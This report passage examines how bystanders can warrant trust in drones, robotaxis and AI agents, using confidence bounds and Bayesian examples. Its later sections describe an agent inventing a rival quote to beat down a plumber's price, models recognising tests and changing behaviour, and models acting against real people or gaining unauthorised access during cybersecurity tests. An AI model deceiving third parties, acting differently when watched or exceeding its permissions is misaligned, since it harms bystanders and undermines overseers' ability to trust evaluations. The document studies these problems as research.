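In Richardson, complaints have so far changed routes more than they have reduced flights. One resident complained about drones over her backyard, where her family swims and cooks. She said Amazon moved the route, and the drones then flew past the front of her house. Amazon has not disclosed how many routes it has changed there.

The city has limited power to do more because it can regulate the site the drones fly from but does not control the airspace. It approved Amazon's operation in December 2025, with flights between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m., and has not added the further limits on hours that residents asked for. In July 2026 the FAA determined that drones like Amazon's would have no "significant impact" on the environment. In the Vanderbilt poll, 77% of respondents thought state and local governments should be able to set stricter rules than the federal ones.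 The Spokesman-Review's *Drones bring packages, plus noise and privacy concerns in Michigan* (2026) describes similar arguments there about who controls the skies.

In Ireland, councils had more influence because the drone company Manna needed planning permission for its hubs. Manna had been delivering mainly takeaways and groceries in the west Dublin suburb of Blanchardstown. A member of a local campaign group told The Irish Times (*‘Peace and quiet’*, 2026) that a drone hovering 15 metres up to make a delivery was too loud to talk over.

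In June 2026, the council covering Dundrum, in south Dublin, refused permission for a new Manna drone delivery hub there, chiefly because of noise, as Deegan (2026) reported in *Planning permission refused for Manna Air delivery hub*. The council had received 216 submissions from the public. Corry (2026) reported in *Bobby Healy's Manna Drones refused permission for aerial delivery hub in Dundrum* that the council found Manna had provided too little evidence about noise and had not properly assessed the effects on wildlife. Shay Brennan, a member of parliament for the area, welcomed the decision in Fianna Fáil's *Deputy Brennan says drone hub refusal is the right decision* (2026), arguing that quiet and safe neighbourhoods should come before faster deliveries.

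A few days later Manna announced that it was grounding its drones across Ireland and blamed the planning system. Councils had also refused permission to keep existing hubs, Corry wrote in *Manna blames planning system setbacks* (2026). The company may have had commercial reasons too, since it lost €16.9 million in 2024. But its delivery revenue had grown more than sixfold, so demand was rising even as neighbours objected.

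The reported reasons for the Dundrum refusal did not include unsafe flying. The planning process required Manna to show that its noise would be acceptable, and the council was not satisfied. Richardson residents have no such process for the flights themselves, so they have to show that a service already operating is doing harm.

### Usefulness and rule-keeping

People's opinions of drones depend heavily on what the drones are for. In Helsinki's 2025 survey, 64% found emergency drones "very acceptable", while responses to commercial and private uses were more negative. In earlier research there, 91% said they would welcome a drone near their home in a life-saving situation. A drone carrying a defibrillator might make as much noise as one carrying a pizza, and could have the same cameras. But emergency flights are rarer and public bodies often run them, so usefulness may not explain the whole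 difference in acceptance.

The Christiansburg survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 58% of respondents said the pandemic had improved their opinion of drone delivery. The drones had become more useful to people who wanted to avoid shops, but nothing suggests that Wing had become better at keeping to its routes or protecting privacy.

Usefulness seems to matter less when drones are near people's homes. Guazzo and colleagues found this in their survey, and Manna's sales were growing when it stopped flying. In Ison's survey of 1,023 Americans, 97.9% supported banning drone hubs near sensitive places such as homes and schools. The sample was far from typical, since about 96% were aged 25 to 39 and a similar share had degrees, but even this young, educated group did not want hubs nearby.

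None of these surveys measured whether people believed that operators kept to their permitted heights, routes and privacy policies. The surveys therefore can't show whether usefulness matters more than rule-keeping, only that people can approve of drones without being able to check whether operators follow the rules. In Richardson, stricter compliance might not help much. Amazon says that the drones residents call too low already fly well below the legal maximum height, and that flying higher would make them quieter on the ground.

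## What observed rule-following can prove

Neighbours under a drone's flight path can check almost nothing, but someone who crosses the road in front of robotaxis every day sees many times how the cars behave. How much those observations prove depends mostly on how many there are and how rare the failure is, so they are much better evidence about missed stops than about fatal crashes.

### What a clean record rules out

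Suppose a resident meets ten robotaxis a day at a crossing for a year, and all of them give way. That makes 3,650 encounters without a failure. If the cars fail with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

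The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,650 encounters, the bound is about 1 in 1,200. The resident can rule out a fleet that ignores one pedestrian in 500, but not one that ignores one in 2,000. Someone who crosses in front of a robotaxi twice a day would meet a 1-in-1,200 failure about every 20 months, so even this long record can't rule out a fleet that most people would call dangerous.

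The bound also depends on every encounter being a real test. If the resident was in a car's way only one time in ten, $n$ is 365 and the bound is about 1 in 120. On pavements, where pedestrians do most of the yielding, a delivery robot could have hundreds of smooth encounters but face very few tests. If all the encounters happen at one crossing in daylight, the resident will never see a fault that appears only at night.

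Fatal crashes are far rarer than missed stops. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, used the same reasoning to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to match human drivers. Their benchmark was the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate for 2025 was almost the same, at 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. With confidence $C$ and a failure rate of $F$ per mile, the distance is

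$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-0.0000000109)}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A resident who has ten encounters a day, and sees 100 metres of driving at each, would see 227 miles in a year. About 1.2 million such residents, all watching different stretches of driving and none seeing a death, would together see 275 million miles in that year.

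More frequent events need much less driving, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as safe as human drivers, if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Safer than human drivers, if their true rate is 20% lower (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

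Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. They had passed 220 million by the end of March, Waymo (2026) reported on its blog. At about 50 million miles a quarter, they must have passed 275 million in July. But 275 million miles is the minimum for a statistical test on deaths only if the fleet has had none. In August a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo may have been blameless, but the death rate for human drivers includes such deaths too. One death raises the minimum to about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that its cars have not driven far enough for a test on deaths alone. Its advantage on injuries is clear because injuries are common and the difference is large.

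### One violation after a thousand clean encounters

An upper bound doesn't account for what the resident believed beforehand or show how far a single violation should change their mind. For that, it helps to compare a careful fleet, which commits one visible violation in 10,000 encounters, with a careless one, which commits one in 500. The resident initially thinks the fleet is equally likely to be either, so the odds are 1 to 1.

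A careful fleet would produce 1,000 clean encounters in a row about 90% of the time, and a careless one about 14% of the time. Dividing one by the other gives the new odds that the fleet is careful:

$$\frac{0.9999^{1000}}{0.998^{1000}}=\frac{0.905}{0.135}=6.7$$

Then a car runs a red light in front of the resident. A careless fleet is 20 times as likely to do this at any given encounter, so the odds fall by a factor of 20:

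$$6.7\times\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/500}=\frac{6.7}{20}\approx 0.34$$

| Point in the record | Odds that the fleet is careful | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After 1,000 clean encounters | 6.7 to 1 | 87% |
| After one violation | about 1 to 3 | 25% |
| After 575 more clean encounters | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After another 1,000 clean encounters | 6.7 to 1 | 87% |

Each encounter without a violation raises the odds by only 0.2%, so it takes almost 1,600 of them to offset one violation. Someone who loses faith in a fleet after seeing one of its cars run a red light may therefore be reasoning well, even if the fleet had followed the rules for years.

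Neighbours who see the same things can still disagree. After the violation, one who started at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the fleet would end at 3 to 1 in favour, while one who started at 9 to 1 against would end at about 27 to 1 against.

The resident also has to be sure that what they saw was a violation. Suppose a legal manoeuvre by either fleet looks illegal from the pavement once in 1,000 encounters. The careful fleet then appears to break a rule 11 times in 10,000 encounters and the careless one 30 times. An apparent violation lowers the odds that the fleet is careful from 6.7 to 1 to only about 2.5 to 1, because most of the careful fleet's apparent violations are mistakes by the observer. Giving machines discretion that bystanders can't interpret therefore protects careful fleets from unfair suspicion, but it also makes careless fleets harder to identify.

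The starting odds matter even more for deaths. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who cannot say how likely every possible crash rate is, but can defend one statement, such as being 90% confident that the car meets its design goal. The paper proves that the most cautious beliefs compatible with such a statement assign all the probability to two crash rates, one good and one bad, much like the two fleets above.

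In one example, the design goal is 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars meet this goal starts at odds of 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, to conclude that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Every million miles without a death raises the odds by about 1.1%, so the assessor needs 69 million miles without one. An assessor who is only 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million.

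By the same formula, one death raises the first assessor's 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The cautious assessor has to allow that a good fleet might almost never kill anyone, which would make a death strong evidence that the fleet is bad. That allowance is extreme, because Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death in a quadrillion miles. If a good fleet's death rate exactly matched its design goal, the figure would be about 500 million miles.

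In their account, high starting confidence could come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. A bystander at a crossing has no access to that work, so their starting confidence depends on their opinion of the company and its regulator.

### Whether the visible rule bears on the hidden risk

The resident's record is evidence of how the cars behave at red lights and crossings. It supports a conclusion about something hidden, such as how well the cars detect people, only if the cars are more likely to follow the rules when that hidden property is good. If honest and dishonest companies' cars stop at crossings equally often, seeing even a thousand stops doesn't change the odds that a company is honest.

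A bystander learns most about a machine from situations that a bad one would handle poorly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car with good detection stops for a person in plain view 99.99% of the time, and a car with poor detection does so 99.9% of the time. Seeing one such stop barely changes the odds that the car has good detection. For someone in dark clothes, half hidden by a parked van at night, the figures might be 99% and 80%. Ten clean stops of this kind would multiply the odds of good detection by 8.4, and it would take nearly 2,400 ordinary stops to do the same. However, it would be dangerous for a bystander to test a car by stepping out in these more difficult situations.

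The economist Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* explains why some visible acts reveal hidden qualities. In its simplest example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Each unit of education takes effort equivalent to 1 for a less productive worker and 0.5 for a more productive one. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Those 1.5 units raise a worker's pay by 1 but take effort equivalent to 1.5 for a less productive worker and 0.75 for a more productive one, so only the more productive workers get the education. It works as a signal, even if it teaches them nothing useful, because it takes more effort for those who lack the quality.

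A friendly face is a poor signal by this standard, because it costs the same to fit to a safe robot as to an unsafe one. Expense alone doesn't make a signal good either. A robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit loses the same amount of time on a trip whether its sensors are good or bad. Slow driving might still be evidence of the company's priorities, if managers who care less about safety are less willing to give up the fares.

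Publishing crashes and mileage is closer to the kind of signal Spence described. It takes a careful company some staff time, but could damage a careless company's reputation. Waymo's decision to publish its mileage is therefore modest evidence in its favour, in addition to what the figures show. Other operators' silence about their mileage is weaker evidence against them, because a company may also want to keep that information from competitors.

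### One driver in thousands of cars

The drivers of 1,000 human-driven cars may be 1,000 different people, so a resident who sees one drive badly learns little about how the next will drive. Cars that share software drive in much the same way, so a resident can better predict what the next car will do from the cars already seen. For the same reason, a fault in one car is a reason to look for it in the others.

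After a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, Austin's school district checked footage from its own buses and found Waymo's cars doing the same thing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. If a human driver had passed the bus in Atlanta, the district would have had no reason to check.

The same reasoning limits how long evidence lasts. When a company updates its software, the clean encounters before the update are evidence about a different driver, though probably a similar one. Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but pointed out that it assumes neither the system nor its use changes (in a message quoted on an engineers' mailing list by Jones, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Waymo's published comparison pools all its software releases, because splitting the miles by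 release would weaken the statistics. The more recent miles count for more only because there are more of them.

Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of an old record carries over to a new version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles that the confident assessor needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million miles without a death, which would take about five weeks at Waymo's recent pace. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which would take about ten months. A company that often made large changes before completing the required miles would keep losing some of the confidence it had earned.

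Engineers in other industries face the same problem when they want to reuse a product because it has worked well elsewhere. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a recommendation that, for the two strictest safety levels, a product should have a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed records of even minor changes. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours. But the public has no detailed record of changes to the cars, so a bystander doesn't know how many of those hours still count.

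After a repair, it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assume that the repair changed nothing, than to start the count again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes this result, which Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997. In the two-fleet example, a resident who starts again from even odds after the violation will be at 6.7 to 1 after another 1,000 clean encounters, while one who keeps the violation on the record will be at only 2.2 to 1.

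The school-bus fault supports this caution. Waymo wrote on 5 November 2025 that updates were in place, but Austin ISD, the city's school district, complained in a letter to the company of five violations after that date. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November. But the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest only days earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

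### Conduct that changes under test

All these calculations assume that the machine would behave the same way if nobody were watching, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

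The test readings were accurate, but a car with cheating software was as likely to pass as a clean one. A pass therefore left the odds that a car was clean unchanged, and testing more cars in the laboratory would not have helped. The cheating came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in the cars and measured their emissions on ordinary drives, which the software did not recognise as tests.

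None of the evidence on robotaxis suggests cheating like Volkswagen's, and it would be harder to do. Volkswagen's software could exploit the differences between a laboratory and a road. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian nearly always does so in front of a potential witness, because the pedestrian is there. It could still drive better near police cars than elsewhere, which would give officers too favorable an impression of it.

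Companies can also cause a milder version of the problem without meaning to deceive anyone. If most complaints are about crossings, engineers will spend more time on them. The cars will improve where people watch them, so their behavior there will become a less reliable guide to how they handle everything else.

### Four conditions for warranted trust

A bystander's trust is warranted if it would fall when the machine became less trustworthy. When that trust comes from watching the machine follow rules, this requires four things.

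Following a rule is evidence of safety only if a machine that became more dangerous in the way that matters would have to break the rule more often. Stopping for school buses meets this condition well, because a car that drives past a stopped bus exposes children to the danger the rule addresses. Paying for parking is weak evidence, because a car could become more dangerous to people and still pay every time.

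The behavior people see must also be representative of the conditions in which the harm would occur, including the current software. San Franciscans who watched Waymo's cars on city streets in October 2026 had good evidence of how the cars drove there but almost none of how they handled closed freeway lanes, so their trust was warranted only for city streets.

Observed rule-following shows how a machine normally behaves only if the machine doesn't behave differently when watched. Bystanders can rarely verify this themselves, but unexpected checks help. Road tests, for example, exposed Volkswagen diesel cars that had met emissions limits in the lab but exceeded them in normal driving. Similarly, a hundred people who see a robotaxi in unplanned situations provide a better test than a scheduled inspection, if someone collects their observations.

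Violations must have consequences. This condition differs from the others because one person's trust could in principle respond to a machine's conduct without it, but in practice one person sees too little. A resident who has 200 encounters with a fleet that breaks the rule in one of every 500 has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no violations, so their trust often won't fall when it should. If other people's reports lead to fines, repairs or a suspended permit, the resident is protected even if they never saw a violation. Consequences also give a company a reason to keep following the rule after the public stops paying attention.

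Observing a machine for longer doesn't give better evidence that it is safe if the rule it follows is unrelated to the harm in question, or if it behaves differently when observed. Unrepresentative observations are a lesser problem because they still support a claim about the conditions in which they were made.

### Relying on institutions instead

One objection is that bystanders don't need to judge safety from what they see. People step into lifts without counting safe journeys, because they assume an inspector has checked the cable. Regulators and insurers can likewise pool data from millions of miles of driving, while a resident sees only a few hundred. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that driverless technology should be judged by data from millions of miles, not by overreactions to "a single viral video".

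The objection is largely right, as the two-fleet example shows. Suppose that a regulator would by now have suspended 80% of careless fleets and, by mistake, 5% of careful ones. The odds that a fleet still running is careful are then 4.75 times what they would otherwise be, an increase that would otherwise take about 820 clean encounters to establish. A newcomer who has never seen a robotaxi could reasonably give the fleet that much extra trust on the first day.

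But this works only if the regulator would suspend a careless fleet. If it never suspends anyone, bystanders can't infer anything about the cars from their still being on the road. Trust in an institution therefore has to meet the same test as trust in a machine. Bystanders need some reason to think that the regulator's approval depends on safety, such as a record of acting against companies. California's suspension of Cruise and its freeway ban on Waymo are evidence of this kind, and a San Franciscan can probably learn more from them than from another year of watching cars stop.

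Institutions also have less to go on than the objection implies, because most operators keep their mileage private. Even for Waymo, results from IIHS, the insurers' research institute, varied a lot between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix to slightly above it in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco it was 35% below. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, however, show its biggest improvement in San Francisco. Both could be right because the measures differ, but a San Francisco resident who wanted to know how much safer the cars are there would get two very different answers.

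The institute's three researchers also had to classify several hundred crash descriptions by hand, a method that IIHS calls unsustainable as fleets grow. Such data could not exist before the cars were on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many were in use. Bystanders are therefore exposed to the cars while the data meant to reassure them is still being collected.

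Adkins's remark about viral videos is half right. Over a million encounters, the careful fleet would commit 100 violations and the careless one 2,000. If people film and post one violation in 50, there would be about two videos of the careful fleet and 40 of the careless one. The chance of at least one video is 86% for the careful fleet and almost 100% for the careless one, so learning that a video exists should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often the cars break rules. The same violation would be much stronger evidence to a resident who saw it among their own 1,000 encounters.

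A video can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to look for, and cars that share software may all fail in the same way. The Atlanta case gave little indication of how often Waymo's cars broke the law, but a school district in another state learned from it which footage to check.

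## What outsiders can see of an AI agent

Austin's school district could check how Waymo's cars behaved around its buses because the buses carried cameras. People who deal with AI agents rarely have a similar record. An agent works inside its user's accounts and on its operator's computers, and other people see only what it sends them, such as an email or an order.

An agent's bystanders include the people it emails, the shops it buys from, the websites it reads and the colleagues whose shared files it edits. Their interests differ more than pedestrians' do. For example, a shop gains a sale, while a website that depends on advertising may gain only a visitor that doesn't look at the adverts.

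Personal agents are quickly becoming cheaper. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, who had previously needed a $100 plan. OpenAI also brought Dots to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They can also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026), so a website may have no sign that an agent is browsing instead of the customer.

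Meta launched a rival agent, Muse, in September. It books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). It runs on a dedicated computer with its own browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*.

Several of the everyday uses in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* involve people other than the user. A dot might ask a shop for a refund once its user approves, help rearrange volunteers' shifts at an event, or keep looking for customers for a small business. Other bystanders never hear from the agent. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that Muse's memory could hold details about users' friends, relatives and contacts, and that 3.9 billion Meta users could add to it. Non-users whose details it holds are in much the same position as neighbours who don't know what a drone's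 camera has recorded.

### A repair booked by email

Suppose a homeowner asks his agent to get a boiler repaired by Friday for under £200. The agent finds a local plumber and emails her from the homeowner's account. She offers to come on Thursday for £190. The agent thanks her, writes that another firm has offered £160, and asks whether she can come closer to that. She agrees to £165. The agent confirms the time, adds it to his calendar and tells him it saved him £25.

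The agent falsely told the plumber that another firm had quoted £160. It had found that figure on a website, where it was the price of an annual service. The plumber lost £25 and is unlikely to find out that the quote was false. Every email she received was prompt and polite, and would have read the same if the quote had been real.

The homeowner sees the agent's summary. He could open the emails it sent, but he has little reason to, because the repair is booked for less than he expected. The operator could see far more, including the homeowner's request, the web page with the £160 price and any reasoning the agent wrote down. Its privacy rules determine how much of this its staff may look at, and nothing about this booking would catch their attention. A regulator would probably hear of the booking only if someone complained, and the plumber doesn't know she has grounds to.

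| Who is looking | Repair booked by an agent | Robotaxi at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| User or passenger | The agent's summary, and its emails if they open them | The stop, from inside the car |
| Plumber or pedestrian | The emails addressed to her | The car's speed and whether it stops |
| Other people nearby | Nothing | The same stop |
| Operator | Instructions, pages read, messages and written reasoning, within its privacy rules | Sensor recordings, software and remote workers' answers |
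| Regulator | Little, unless somebody complains | Crash reports and police notices |

The pedestrian can see the act that matters, whether the car stops, but the plumber can see only the agent's sentence and not the facts that determine whether it is honest. Like the people in the Leeds simulator who watched the car's light instead of its speed, she relies on a signal, but she has no equivalent of the car's speed to check.

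She could ask the agent whether the quote was real, but the answer would come from the same system that made the claim. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) makes a similar point about what agents tell their users. An agent produces the account of its own work, so that account is not independent evidence of what the agent did.

### Unsettled rules and scattered observations

AI agents have trouble meeting each of the four conditions for warranted trust: a rule that bears on the harm, representative observations, the same behaviour when nobody is watching, and consequences for violations.

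The most important rules for a robotaxi are written down, but people agree much less about what an agent owes a plumber. This homeowner never asked his agent to bluff about rival quotes. Human customers sometimes do, and tradespeople presumably allow for it. Bluffing does little harm when one customer does it, but could push down prices across a whole trade if thousands of agents did the same.

Permissions can be just as unclear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to edit but had not been asked to. A colleague who found those changes might struggle to say which rule the agent had broken.

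A plumber can see that an AI agent is polite and replies quickly, but a dishonest agent can do both as easily as an honest one. These qualities may reassure her, but by Spence's reasoning they are poor signals of honesty. A considerate message used to take its sender some effort. In the experiments in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people thought messages labelled as AI-assisted revealed less about the sender's character. This seems sensible, but they needed the label to know which messages to discount.

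Appointments are better evidence. If the homeowner is in on Thursday and pays £165, the plumber learns that this agent's bookings are real, but not whether its quotes are.

She also sees very few cases. Suppose she takes 60 bookings from agents in a year, and all 60 customers are at home and pay. At 95% confidence, she can only rule out a failure rate above about one in 20. She has no record of false quotes, because she can't tell them from real ones. Two plumbers who compared their quotes might discover that neither had offered £160, but sharing prices with a competitor may break competition law.

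Even 60 good bookings are weak evidence about the next one. Users give their agents different instructions, whereas a robotaxi passenger can't tell the car to run red lights. The software also changes quickly. According to Forlini, in November alone OpenAI began sending different kinds of Dots tasks to different AI models and released two new models. The plumber's next customer could have the same brand of agent running on a different model.

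### Models that recognise tests

The plumber can't tell whether an agent bargains more honestly when someone is checking, so she has to rely on tests by developers and outside evaluators. The test results have become harder to interpret because recent models often consider whether they are being tested.

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that leading models were increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

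Developers report the same about their own models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document describing the model's tests, Anthropic called rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Testers therefore can't catch every case by reading what the model writes. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse.

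In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which were cleaner in the laboratory. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and a correct purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly.

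Other results fit the Volkswagen pattern better. In the robot-control tests in *SayDo* (2026), the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not, though the suspicion didn't seem to affect outcomes systematically. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. Its predecessor's rate barely changed (57% to 53%). peralice describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task.

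These findings don't necessarily conflict. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains, a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it treats its actions in a simulation as having no consequences. A test result could therefore make the model look better or worse than it is, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model behaved as intended because the model so often mentioned being in a test. That may have been overcautious, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which such remarks had little effect on models' behavior.

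A model that mistakes real people for part of a test is more worrying for bystanders. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 acted against people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people.

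The test is a poor guide to how often a consumer agent would do this. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model was working on a hacking challenge with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. But the people it acted against were bystanders who were not users and had no part in the test.

### What happens after a violation

The plumber can't call on anyone like the California police officers who issue notices to robotaxi companies. She can complain to the homeowner, but he gained £25 from the false quote.

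The checks that companies build into agents also mostly protect users. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that subscribers in the United States can approve Dots' purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. This gives the homeowner a say before the agent spends his money. It wouldn't help the plumber, because she has already agreed to the price by the time he approves it.

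She may not know that an agent was involved, or which company to blame, because the emails came from the homeowner's account. Keverenge says Dots will soon get their own email addresses, which could make both easier to identify. If enough plumbers then complained to the same operator, it could search its records for false quotes.

### Complete records and repeated runs

An operator may be able to see more of an agent's conduct than a robotaxi company can see of a car's. UK AISI lists four things overseers can inspect: a model's internal activity, the reasoning it writes down, its actions, and its messages to other agents. Everything the agent reads and writes passes through a computer that can keep a copy. A car's record depends on what its sensors pick up. Cruise's robotaxi, for example, did not detect the woman underneath it.

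Anthropic has used such records on a large scale. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts; no road regulator could review that many crossings. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the known incidents and no others as serious, and Anthropic notified everyone affected.

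The known incidents by then included a fourth, from January. Anthropic's original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it because the company had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic had a complete record, but it didn't find the incident until more than half a year after it happened.

Investigators can also run an agent on the same task many times. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs of UK AISI's cybersecurity challenge. That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Someone who watched a single run would probably have seen nothing wrong. Robotaxi companies can repeat the same encounter with a pedestrian only in simulation.

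Repeating the boiler repair would be harder, because the operator would have to simulate the plumber. An agent that correctly suspected this might bargain differently than it had with the real plumber. Järviniemi and colleagues faced this difficulty with their recreated test, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

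UK AISI concludes that current oversight methods largely work well for today's systems. But it expects the basis for these methods to weaken, because they depend on features that may not last, such as models reasoning in text that people can read. The operator also holds the evidence, which may give it good reason to trust the agent. The plumber benefits only if the operator, or an auditor it lets in, looks for conduct that harms people like her.

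### Whether displayed reasoning earns trust

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed wanted greater transparency about what the agent was doing. Some of those interviewed trusted agents without it because of past experience or other safeguards.

More detail doesn't always help people catch mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent that lists its steps and takes screenshots as it works. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

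In later rounds, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A redesigned display helped another 12 people find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The studies were small, but participants could see the agent's whole process, far more than an outsider such as a plumber dealing with the agent can see.

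In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people predict hiring decisions with advice from an AI. For the second half, the researchers also gave participants a rating of each candidate's personality and told them that the AI lacked it. Participants who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time. Those who also saw its reasoning agreed about 81.5% of the time, whether the reasoning was brief or long. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, and by 15 or 16 among those who did. The effect is modest, but seeing the AI's reasoning led people to make less use of what only they knew.

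Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) conclude in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. They gave people exam problems too hard for most of them to check, along with an AI's answers, half of which were correct. Participants accepted 64.5% of the answers when they saw the AI's full reasoning and 57.3% when they saw only the answer.

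But the paper's figures suggest that showing the reasoning raised acceptance almost entirely for correct answers. People accepted 76% of correct answers when they saw the reasoning and 61% when they didn't, but about 54% of wrong answers either way. When they saw arguments both for and against an answer, they accepted about 47% of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so none of these differences is reliable. The evidence that displayed reasoning raises trust is stronger than the evidence that it does so whether or not the answer is correct.

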